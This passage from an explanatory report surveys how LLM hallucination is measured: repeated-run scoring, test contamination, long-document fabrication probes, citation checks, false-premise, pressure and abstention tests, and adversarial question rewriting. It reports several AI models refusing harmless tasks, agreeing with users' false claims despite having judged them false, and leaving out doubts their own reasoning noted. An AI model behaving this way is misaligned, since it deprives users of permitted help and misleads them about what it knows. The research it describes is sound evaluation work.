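The tests so far mostly take one answer to each question. AA-Omniscience can do this because its overall score barely varied when Jackson and colleagues ran it ten times on a sample of models. But individual answers can change from run to run even when the average is steady, and someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees only one of those answers.

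Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, released November 2026) has 544 short tasks that most people can do, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants. Every model attempts every task six times, without tools.

The main score is the probability that a model answers all four tasks in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. If a model got *c* of its six attempts at a task right, the chance that four attempts picked at random from the six are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Six correct attempts give 1, five give one third, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give zero. The family's score is the product of these values over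 its four tasks, so one wrong answer in 24 attempts lowers it from 1 to one third.

| Model | One attempt correct | All sixteen correct | All sixteen correct at low reasoning effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 61.1% |

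The first two columns of figures come from each model's highest tested effort. The sixteen-answer scores have margins of error of roughly four to eight points. Astra and Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on a single attempt but more than 29 apart when every answer must be right. Nearly every model could solve at least one task in every family. About half the shortfall came from tasks a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from tasks it sometimes got right.

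Most of these failures are not hallucinations in the sense of invented facts. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to misreading an image. A confident miscount of coffee mugs would be a hallucination under Norman and colleagues' definition, but probably not under Fan and colleagues', which excludes reasoning errors. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a changed riddle or accepted a false premise, which is closer to the usual meaning of hallucination. The exam also treats abstention differently from AA-Omniscience, because it counts a refusal as a failure. Safety refusals on harmless tasks lowered Opus 5.5's score by about four points.

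The tasks are also less easy than the name suggests. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its original task, and even on these the average person, working without a calculator or other aids, was right 90.8% of the time. Each person tried each task once, so nobody knows how often a human would get all sixteen right. The tasks are also not a sample of everyday questions, because each was included only if at least one of a panel of leading models failed it. The method still applies to hallucination testing. A tester who wants to know whether a system will invent a drug dose should ask for the dose many times, in several wordings, and report how often every answer was right.

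### Saturation and contamination

Fixed question sets become less useful over time in two ways. The first is *saturation*, when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give the example of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test on which leading models now score above 90%. At that level, much of the difference between two models' scores may come from faulty questions or luck.

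The remedy is to replace the easy questions, but the new scores can't then be compared with older ones. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. How much a score changes depends on its formula. Suppose an older version had 30 more questions for every 100 in the present one, and Fable answered all the extra ones correctly. Fable would have had 109 right and 12 wrong out of 130, for a net score of about 75 instead of 67. Its hallucination rate would have been 57% either way, because that formula doesn't include correct answers. But the share of all questions it answered wrongly would have been 9% instead of 12%.

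*Contamination* means that a model's training data includes test material, so a good score may reflect memorisation of the test. In a closed-book test, the training data is supposed to contain the facts but not the questions paired with their reference answers. The prompts for FActScore and LongFact have been public for years, so a developer could train on them by accident or to improve a score.

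Most newer tests keep the bulk of their questions private. Humanity's First Exam publishes 112 of its 544 tasks. AA-Omniscience originally published 600 of its 6,000 questions, and version 1.1 compares scores on the public and private parts. Across 86 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If developers had widely trained on the public questions, models should have done better on them. This comparison can't detect a leak that affects both parts equally.

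Such a leak could happen because testers usually reach commercial models through the developer's servers, which then receive the private questions. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a Google DeepMind pilot that runs tests in cryptographically secure environments (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). Google also has a potential conflict of interest because it owns the private part of Humanity's First Exam, enters its own models and uses one of them as the grader, although OpenAI's models took the top two places.

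A contamination-free question set that still separates the models can show which one does best under the test conditions, but not how they would respond to other conditions, where their ranking may differ. In the table above, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Neon by almost seven points at the highest effort setting but trails it by more than twelve at the low one, because Astra's score fell by 18 points between the two settings while Neon's hardly changed. Kelly and colleagues could see this only because they reran the same tasks with one setting changed.

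## Experiments that vary the system: input length, temperature, search, reasoning and conversation length

Two studies from early 2026 repeated their tests under different settings, together covering most of the settings an operator controls. One gave models long collections of documents and varied the input length, temperature and hardware. The other held short conversations with models and varied web search and reasoning effort. Both tested models from 2025 or earlier, which newer models have since overtaken, so the differences between settings are more informative than the hallucination rates.

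### Questions about generated documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered questions about a collection of documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words. Roig repeated the test at 128,000 tokens with the 26 models that support that length, and at 200,000 tokens with 11 of them. Roig ran every combination of model, length and hardware at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, eight times each. The experiment used 172 billion tokens.

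Roig's method, called RIKER, starts with the right answers, whereas most document-based tests start with existing documents and then need people or models to work out the answers.

1. A program fills a database with invented entities and facts about them.
2. Fixed templates turn the records into readable documents. No language model helps to write them.
3. The program produces questions whose answers it can look up in the same database.
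4. It compares each model's answers with the database, so scoring needs neither a human nor an AI grader.

Changing the random seed (the number that determines the random choices) produces new documents that no model can have seen in training.

Some of the questions ask for one fact from one document. Others require combining facts from many documents, for example by counting or adding. The rest are fabrication probes, which ask about things the documents don't contain. To take an invented example, suppose one document is a lease for a tenant called Harlow Foods. One kind of probe might ask when Marlin Bakery's lease ends, even though no document mentions that tenant. The other kind might ask how many parking spaces Harlow's lease includes, even though that lease has no entry for parking. The correct response to both is that the documents don't contain the answer. The database lists everything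 the documents contain, so any other answer can be marked wrong without judging its plausibility. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of these probes that a model gets wrong.

### Input length

The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that some of the models reached at any temperature.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
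| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.44% | 52.22% | 52.09% |

At 32,000 tokens the lowest rate was 1.19% and the median was about 25%. At 200,000 tokens the lowest rate was 10.25%, about nine times as high. Part of that increase comes from a change in the models tested, because Roig did not run the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens on the longest input.

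Comparing each model with itself at different lengths is fairer, and the results vary widely between models. Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 invented answers at exactly the same rate at 32,000 tokens, so a test at only that length would have shown no difference between them. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 invented answers almost seven times as often. Its overall accuracy fell from 93% to 38%, although Roig used only lengths that each model is supposed to support. Because Roig tested only three lengths, the results don't show where between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens the drop began.

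Longer input didn't always increase fabrication. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the lowest fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven. GLM 4.7 was one of the seven, but its rate more than quadrupled at the next input length, so a model that improves at one length may still get worse at another.

Accuracy fell more consistently, with all but one of the 26 models doing worse at 128,000 tokens and a median drop of 10.4 percentage points. The exception was a tiny model that got most questions wrong at both lengths. Accuracy fell most on questions that combine several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of these correctly at 32,000 tokens but 61% at 200,000, while its accuracy on single-document questions fell from 93% to 82%.

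Roig used the same templates and question types throughout, so these comparisons isolate length better than Vectara's, where each length group contained different articles. They don't isolate it completely, because a longer collection also holds more documents, which gives a model more similar records to confuse. One long document padded with irrelevant text might have a different effect.

Roig tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *HALC-Bench*, a commercial benchmark by Dilmegani last updated in August 2026, includes them. Its 204 questions are each about a metric that is missing from the document. It places long texts at the beginning, middle and end of the context window, the maximum input a model accepts. GPT-5.5 handled 98.1% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, GLM-5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as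 an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable. Newer models can evidently do well on this test, though a strong general model like Opus 4.8 may still do badly. Context windows also differ in size between models, so the inputs may not have been equally long.

### Temperature

In Roig's experiment, temperature zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, and one of the higher temperatures did so in the other 48. Operators often set the temperature to zero in the hope that the model will stick to the facts, but here that setting did not reliably minimise fabrication.

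Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. The count doesn't support that, because it compares zero with three other settings combined. If temperature made no difference, zero would come first in about 22 of the 90 combinations, and it came first in 42. Unless nearly all of the other 48 went to a single temperature, zero was the setting most likely to come first, though one couldn't safely assume it would for any particular model.

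The differences between temperature settings were mostly small. Fan and colleagues found the same in their test of cited claims, where Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature zero and 59.6% at temperature one.

Temperature zero had a clearer drawback with long inputs, because some models repeated themselves until they hit the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14.05% of its answers at temperature zero and in 2.05% at temperature one. Most models never did this at 32,000 tokens. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next token, so it can't leave the loop once repetition becomes the most likely continuation. These answers aren't necessarily hallucinations, but testers have to decide how to count them, because excluding them changes the denominator of the hallucination rate.

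### Hardware and software

Roig ran models on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips and found little difference. The main comparison tested seven models at temperature zero. Between Nvidia and AMD chips, overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point and fabrication rates differed by up to 2.58 points. Qwen3 235B had the largest gap in fabrication rates, but its rate also differed by more than two points between two servers with identical Nvidia chips (24.01% and 21.63%). Many of the small differences between temperatures may therefore be noise as well.

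The exception was DeepSeek V3.1, which fabricated 14.38% of the time on AMD chips and 6.35% on Nvidia's. Roig suspects that the serving software caused the difference, because the Nvidia servers ran a version about two months newer. If so, a routine software update can more than halve a fabrication rate, yet few published hallucination rates are accompanied by the software version.

### Finding facts and declining to invent them

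Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was good at finding facts. At 32,000 tokens, it answered 90.18% of single-document questions correctly, close to GLM 4.5 Air's 91.47%. But when the text didn't contain the answer, it made one up 49.50% of the time, compared with 3.37% for GLM 4.5 Air. A test with only answerable questions would not have shown this difference. All four figures are the models' best results at any temperature.

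The gap between the two models depends on how often users ask questions that the documents don't answer. If one question in 20 has no answer in the documents, Llama would get about 12% of all questions wrong and GLM 4.5 Air about 8%. If half the questions have no answer, the figures would be about 30% and 6%. The second case is plausible, because people often search a contract to find out whether it contains a certain clause.

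Size doesn't explain the difference in fabrication rates. Llama 3.1's largest version, with 405 billion parameters, fabricated 26.51% of the time, but the 8-billion version did better than the 70-billion one, at 39.98%. Roig argues that a model's family matters more than its size, and that developers must have trained some families to resist fabrication. The training explanation is plausible, but family is a weak guide for buyers, because Qwen models ranged from 7.04% to 57.44% and GLM 4.7's rate was more than double GLM 4.6's.

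Roig's documents are generated from templates, which allows exact scoring but makes them less realistic. They are all in English and lack the superseded versions, typing errors and badly scanned tables found in a company's files. A model that handles them well could still report last year's price from an old draft.

### Conversations with required citations

Fan and colleagues' benchmark, described earlier, tests models' factual claims over three answers with required citations. The legal questions come mostly from an existing set that includes bar exam questions. The research questions come from paper abstracts; half of the papers have 5 to 30 citations and half have more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published guidelines. In programming, where citations are rare, the grader instead looks for packages, installation commands and functions that don't exist.

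The published rates are based on only some of the 950 opening questions. Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations each for law, research and medicine, and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. For programming, they checked all 600 answers from 200 conversations.

Another language model writes the follow-up questions, so the conversation develops naturally, but the experiment is less controlled than Roig's. Two configurations of the same model get the same opening question but different follow-ups, because their first answers differ. The simulated user is also unusually cooperative. It stays on topic, asks sensible questions and doesn't try to mislead the model.

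### Web search

On average across the four subjects, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter. The results for individual subjects were less consistent.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
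| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search lowered Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by more than 50 points in research and medicine, but the rate rose by 3.3 points in programming. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did much better in programming and slightly worse in law. The worse results for Opus 4.5 in programming and GPT-5.2-thinking in law could both be due to chance. Even if all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points for the programming difference and more than three for the legal one. Search therefore had no clear benefit in these two cases.

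With search on, Opus 4.5 had a lower average hallucination rate than GPT-5.2-thinking, but GPT-5.2-thinking's rate in programming was about half as high as Opus 4.5's, so it would have been the better choice for a software company.

Search has fewer errors to correct on well-documented topics. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives GPT-5-thinking rates of 1.1% to 3.7% on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, while *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives 0.7% to 1.0%. In Fan and colleagues' test, the same model averaged 64.8% without search. Harder questions, required citations and a different grader together account for the gap between the two sets of results without search.

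### Wrong references and unsupported claims

A citation can fail because the work doesn't exist, because its details are wrong, or because a real, correctly cited work doesn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues describe a model that cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA requires questions whose answers don't change over time. A reader who looked up the citation might well miss the error, because the paper is real and on the right subject.

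With search, wrong references on the research questions fell from 28.1% of claims to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The rates for unsupported content also fell, but they appear to include the wrong references, because the grader is instructed to fail a claim's content whenever its reference fails. Subtracting the wrong-reference rate from the unsupported-content rate gives a rough estimate of the share of claims that cited a sound reference that didn't support them.

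| Configuration, research questions | Wrong reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Unsupported share of soundly referenced claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | about 46% | about 64% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | about 45% | about 48% |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | about 45% | about 74% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | about 23% | about 24% |

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking became more accurate about the works it cited, as the last column shows. But it also cited many more real works, so its answers contained just as many misleading citations as before, and only the easily detected kind became rare.

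Fan and colleagues point out that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model might therefore see only a title and a short extract and guess the rest. They also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, so some of Opus 4.5's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read. That can be a reasonable strategy, but a researcher may want the original paper.

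### Later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes. To check, they counted how many of the wrong references in the first answers to research questions came back later. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2, so most wrong references didn't reappear, though a false claim can mislead a model without the reference being repeated. The later questions may also have been harder, since follow-ups tend to ask for more detail.

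Length alone is an unlikely explanation. Without search, three questions and three answers would normally total far fewer than 32,000 tokens, and the better models in Roig's test rarely invented anything even at that length.

In programming, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn. Those conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to a single function or special case, which leaves less room for invention. If that explains the drop, the content of the later questions matters more than their position. Asking the same question once at the start of a conversation and once at the end would separate the effects of content and position, but the benchmark doesn't do this.

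### Reasoning effort

Switching reasoning on greatly reduced hallucination in some models. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, then rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate barely changed with effort, at 46.2% for low, 44.7% for medium and 44.8% for high. Fan and colleagues compared two versions of DeepSeek, which had average rates of 76.8% with reasoning and 75.8% without.

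More reasoning also tends to produce longer answers. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different references with no reasoning and 920 at high effort. Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims per answer, so their rate doesn't show how many false claims an answer contains in total. An answer with 20 claims and a 30% hallucination rate has six false claims, two more than an answer with 10 claims and a 40% rate, even though it scores better on the benchmark.

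Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in three of the four programming languages but raised it in Python, from 22.7% to 30.0%. With 150 answers per language, this increase could be due to chance, although GPT-5's rate in Python also rose.

### Obscure items and invented ones

Fan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, with 350 short questions, to test whether models hallucinate because they will make up anything or because they half know the answer. For artworks and research papers, they asked the same questions about real but obscure items and about items they had invented. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work.

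The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to make guessing worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing. A closed-book test using only invented items would therefore understate how often most models hallucinate, so it should include obscure real items too.

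Roig's models did often invent details about things that don't exist. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one possible reason is that his models were given thousands of words of similar records, any of which could supply a plausible detail. Establishing that a name appears nowhere in a long file is also harder than recognising an unfamiliar name.

The effect of reasoning again depended on the model. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning on, particularly on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

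All the models abstained much more on these short questions than in the long conversations. This is probably partly because the main test requires citations, and a model without search has to produce the names, dates and page numbers from memory. The rates without search are therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misleads someone who asks an ordinary medical question and wants no references.

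### The same model in both experiments

Both studies tested GLM 4.7. In Roig's test, its lowest fabrication rate was 16.27% at 32,000 tokens and 46.73% at 200,000. In Fan and colleagues' test, its average rate without search was 77.1%. These figures measure different failures, under conditions that few users would meet exactly, so none of them is the model's true hallucination rate.

In both studies, the choice of model usually mattered more than the temperature. The effect of one setting also often depended on another. Search helped Opus 4.5 in medicine but not in programming, and temperature zero caused endless repetition mainly when the input was long. Adding up effects from separate experiments is therefore risky.

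For example, the effect of search may depend on input length, because search results add text to the input. Neither study varied both. Doing so takes at least four tests, with short and long inputs, each with and without search. Suppose the hallucination rate on short inputs were 10% without search and 4% with it, and on long inputs 12% without search and 15% with it. Search would then lower the rate by six percentage points on short inputs and raise it by three on long ones. Someone who had tested search only on short inputs could wrongly recommend it for long ones too.

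### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that uses a computer can act on a hallucination as well as state one, for instance by clicking a button that isn't there. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucinated action as one that the agent prefers to the best available action, although its expected result is worse by more than a set tolerance. The best available action depends only on what the agent could have known from the screen, its instructions and its earlier steps, so not knowing about an option hidden in a closed menu isn't a hallucination. Since nobody can calculate the ideal action, *HalluClear* relies on the judgement of experts who see only what the agent saw.

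Jin and colleagues use a broad definition of hallucination that covers four types of misperception, such as seeing an element that doesn't exist, and four types of faulty reasoning, such as ignoring an instruction.

To measure the errors, Jin and colleagues first test AI graders on expert-labelled examples and keep only the graders that are accurate enough. These graders then check the agents' actions on a shared pool of tasks that agents tend to get wrong. The resulting error rates can be used to rank agents, but they will be higher than in ordinary use.

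Jin and colleagues varied the training rather than the operating conditions. They used about 9,000 extra examples to train the agent to observe, reason, act and then check itself. After this training, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked out the right part of the screen 86.6% of the time on one benchmark, up from 77.2%. This gain in accuracy doesn't show when the agent is likely to go wrong. To find that out, a tester would have to keep the agent and its tasks fixed and vary, say, the number of steps or the clutter on the screen. Liu and colleagues came closer to such an experiment with their simulated rooms, where they gave the model the same scene as a list or as a map.

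## Experiments that vary the request: false premises, pressure and language

A tester can also keep the system fixed and vary the wording of the request. The tester asks each question in two versions, one neutral and one with a single change, such as a false assumption. The difference between the two hallucination rates is the effect of that change. Because both versions concern the same fact, hard questions raise both rates, and their difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording.

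Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 neutral questions wrong and 25 of the altered versions wrong, an increase of 15 percentage points. This could mean that 15 answers went from right to wrong, or that 24 went from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right. In the second case, 33 answers changed, so the model is much less stable than it would appear from the 15-point increase. Answers also vary between runs of the same prompt, so the tester should run the neutral version more than once to see how many would have changed anyway.

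An early example is *Deception-Based Benchmarking* (2024), which adapted the multiple-choice test MMLU. Ten small open models answered each question twice, first reasoning freely and then continuing from a misleading sentence, which Gemini 1.5 Pro had written to point towards a randomly chosen wrong answer. All ten did much worse the second time, and at least three fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Phi-3-medium had the highest accuracy when reasoning freely, but it did worse than the smaller Phi-3-mini with misleading openings.

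The benchmark's susceptibility score is accuracy under normal conditions divided by accuracy with the misleading opening, averaged over subjects. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how many correct answers a model lost. A model that drops from 80% to 40% and one that drops from 50% to 25% both score 2, though the first lost 40 correct answers per 100 questions and the second lost 25.

### Invented details in medical cases

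Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and others, working with the Mount Sinai medical school in New York, published a larger test in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. Physicians designed 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A response passed if it expressed doubt, flagged the detail or left it out.

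Hallucination rates for the six models ranged from 50% to 82.7%. The researchers then repeated the test with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. Lowering the temperature had no real effect. Roig also found that temperature matters little, as did Fan and colleagues.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later ran a similar test on GPT-5.

| Model | Without a warning | With a warning |
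| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the six original models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning in the prompt, but much better than GPT-4o with one. A hospital that compared the two models without a warning would therefore have preferred GPT-4o, even if it planned to put a warning in every prompt. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one of the researchers says the warning cut errors "nearly in half", but the average error rate fell by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half.

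A warning could also make a model flag real tests and symptoms as doubtful. A model that flagged everything would score perfectly here, so a tester should also try the warning on cases that contain no false detail.

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) also used invented terms in a 100-question orthodontics test that included 45 fabrication probes.

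### Nudges about films and novels

In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Georgia Tech tested whether models would accept falsehoods that the models themselves had written. Their audit, HAUNT, covers 1,000 highly rated films and 1,000 popular novels and has three steps.

1. A model writes two true and two false statements about each film or novel.
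2. The model sees the statements again without the labels and judges each one true or false, or says it doesn't know.
3. In a new conversation, a user presents the two false statements as favourite scenes. A grader, Mistral Large, decides whether the model goes along with them.

Before this, Dutta and colleagues ran a simpler experiment. After some small talk about a film, the user asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" If the model didn't confirm that the scene existed, the user insisted that it did. The table gives the results for films. The second column leaves out "I don't know" answers, and the last column counts films for which the model confirmed such a scene, either when first asked or after the user insisted.

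| Model | Judged its own statements correctly | Accepted its own false scenes | Confirmed a Hitler scene at once | Confirmed one after either nudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | very rarely | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% | 34.1% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% | 46.1% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% | 58.5% | 77.3% |

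Results on the neutral test in the second column did not predict the results under pressure. Gemini judged its own statements slightly better than Claude did, yet it accepted most of its false scenes, while Claude accepted hardly any. These models are all from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for their successors. Newer versions were not always better, as GPT-4o immediately confirmed a Hitler scene for 33.6% of films, a lower rate than GPT-5's.

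GPT-5 rejected most of the false film scenes it had invented, but it often confirmed a reference to Hitler that wasn't in the film. The invented scenes usually contradict the plot, as when Andy Dufresne is recaptured after escaping from Shawshank. A passing mention of Hitler doesn't, so ruling it out takes knowledge of the whole script.

Some of those confirmations were correct. Dutta and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of the films contain a reference to Hitler. Claude at first confirmed a reference in only 7.8% of them, so if the estimate is right, it missed some real ones. This test has the same weakness as the medical test, which does not penalise a model for excessive doubt.

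Insistence raised the average across 12 models from 40.9% to 53.3%, an increase of about 12 percentage points. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes this as a 28% increase, which is a relative figure.

### Agreement with the user

The HAUNT audit may not measure hallucination at all. Gemini had usually classed the scenes as false a step earlier, so it seems to have had the right answer and agreed with the user anyway, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Dutta and colleagues see signs of it in Gemini's praise for the user's taste ("That's a fantastic choice!"). But some of the "false" scenes may be real. Dutta and colleagues concede that, without an independent record of each plot, they can't tell whether a model changed its answer under pressure or corrected an earlier mistake.

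Mislabelled scenes can't explain much, though. DeepSeek misjudged 8.3% of its own statements about films. Even if all of those were supposed falsehoods, they would make up about 17% of the falsehoods, well below the 64.6% that DeepSeek accepted.

A sycophantic answer that presents something false as fact is still a hallucination. Such answers often add false statements that the user never suggested, as when a model invents dialogue for a scene that doesn't exist. A careful grader would count these additions separately from plain agreement, because they give the user more false information. The misleading openings in *Deception-Based Benchmarking* are hard to explain as politeness, because the false sentence was part of the model's own answer.

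The objection matters for anyone trying to fix the problem. If Gemini can already identify a scene as false, giving it more knowledge of films wouldn't help much, but training it to contradict users might.

### Questions that have no answer

A question can also lead a model to make something up without asserting anything false. For example, a user might ask how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but not give the dog's weight. The right response is to ask for the weight, and a model that gives a dose instead has made the weight up.

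*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains this example and more than 35,000 other unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions are unanswerable for six overlapping reasons: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer has changed since the model was trained, the matter is subjective, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. A failure on these questions is not always a hallucination, because a firm answer to a subjective question may just be an opinion.

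Kirichenko and colleagues took some of their questions from three science and mathematics tests, pairing each original problem with a copy that lacked the information needed to solve it. They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average when they should have, and they did worse even on mathematics, where reasoning improved their accuracy on solvable problems. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further but didn't improve abstention, and on one set made it worse.

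The models' written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but do not state this in their answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped in Kirichenko and colleagues' test, much as the warning did in the medical test.

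These findings concern models from 2024 and early 2025. Fan and colleagues later found that reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate, but most of their questions were answerable, so the results don't conflict.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner paired test on newer models. The researchers wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers. One version of each question offered the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". The other version replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times at high reasoning effort.

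Replacing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. For six of the eight models, the rise wasn't statistically significant after a correction for testing eight models at once. The published abstention rates and overall scores imply roughly these results per 100 responses:

| Model | Right answer offered: chose it | Chose a wrong one | Abstained | Right answer removed: answered anyway |
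| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34 | 3 | 63 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 19 | 36 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 38 | 6 | 90 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58 | 42 | 0 | 98 |

In the first version, about 92% of Astra's attempted answers were right. If it had answered only when it recognised the right option, removing that option should have raised its abstention rate by about 34 points, but the rate rose by only 11. It often seems to have chosen the best remaining option instead of abstaining. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so a few of the "wrong" options may be defensible.

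How often a model answers unanswerable questions also depends on the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 90% of the Arctic questions whose right answer was missing. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also removes right answers but uses a different format. There, Gemini answered 17% of these questions on the reading test QuALITY and 54% on a medical test with images. It had the lowest rate on every benchmark in the paper, while the Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of the unanswerable questions.

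### The same question in another language

A language comparison can use the same paired design, with translation as the single change, but it is difficult to keep everything else fixed. If an AI grader wrongly fails 2% of true answers in English and 8% in Swahili, the scores will differ by six points even if every answer is true. Questions about dates and quantities reduce this problem, because a program can check the number in either language.

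A difference between languages may also reflect the subject matter. Dutta and colleagues found that models agreed less about Indian films than about American ones, although the examples they publish are all in English. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.76 for Hollywood films, 0.69 for world cinema and 0.59 for Bollywood. A tester who asked about Bollywood in Hindi and Hollywood in English would confuse the effect of language with the effect of subject matter, so each question needs to appear in both languages.

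### Questions edited until a model fails

These tests all set their altered questions in advance. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps rewriting a question to make one particular model fail.

1. The target model answers a question about a supplied text.
2. A judge model scores the answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 100 and explains the score.
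3. An editor model reads the answer and the explanation and rewrites the question.
4. The target answers the new version. From the second rewrite on, it also sees the criticism of its previous answer and an instruction to hallucinate less.
5. The process stops after two falling scores in a row, or after five or ten rewrites, depending on the model. The rewrite with the highest score becomes the stress test.

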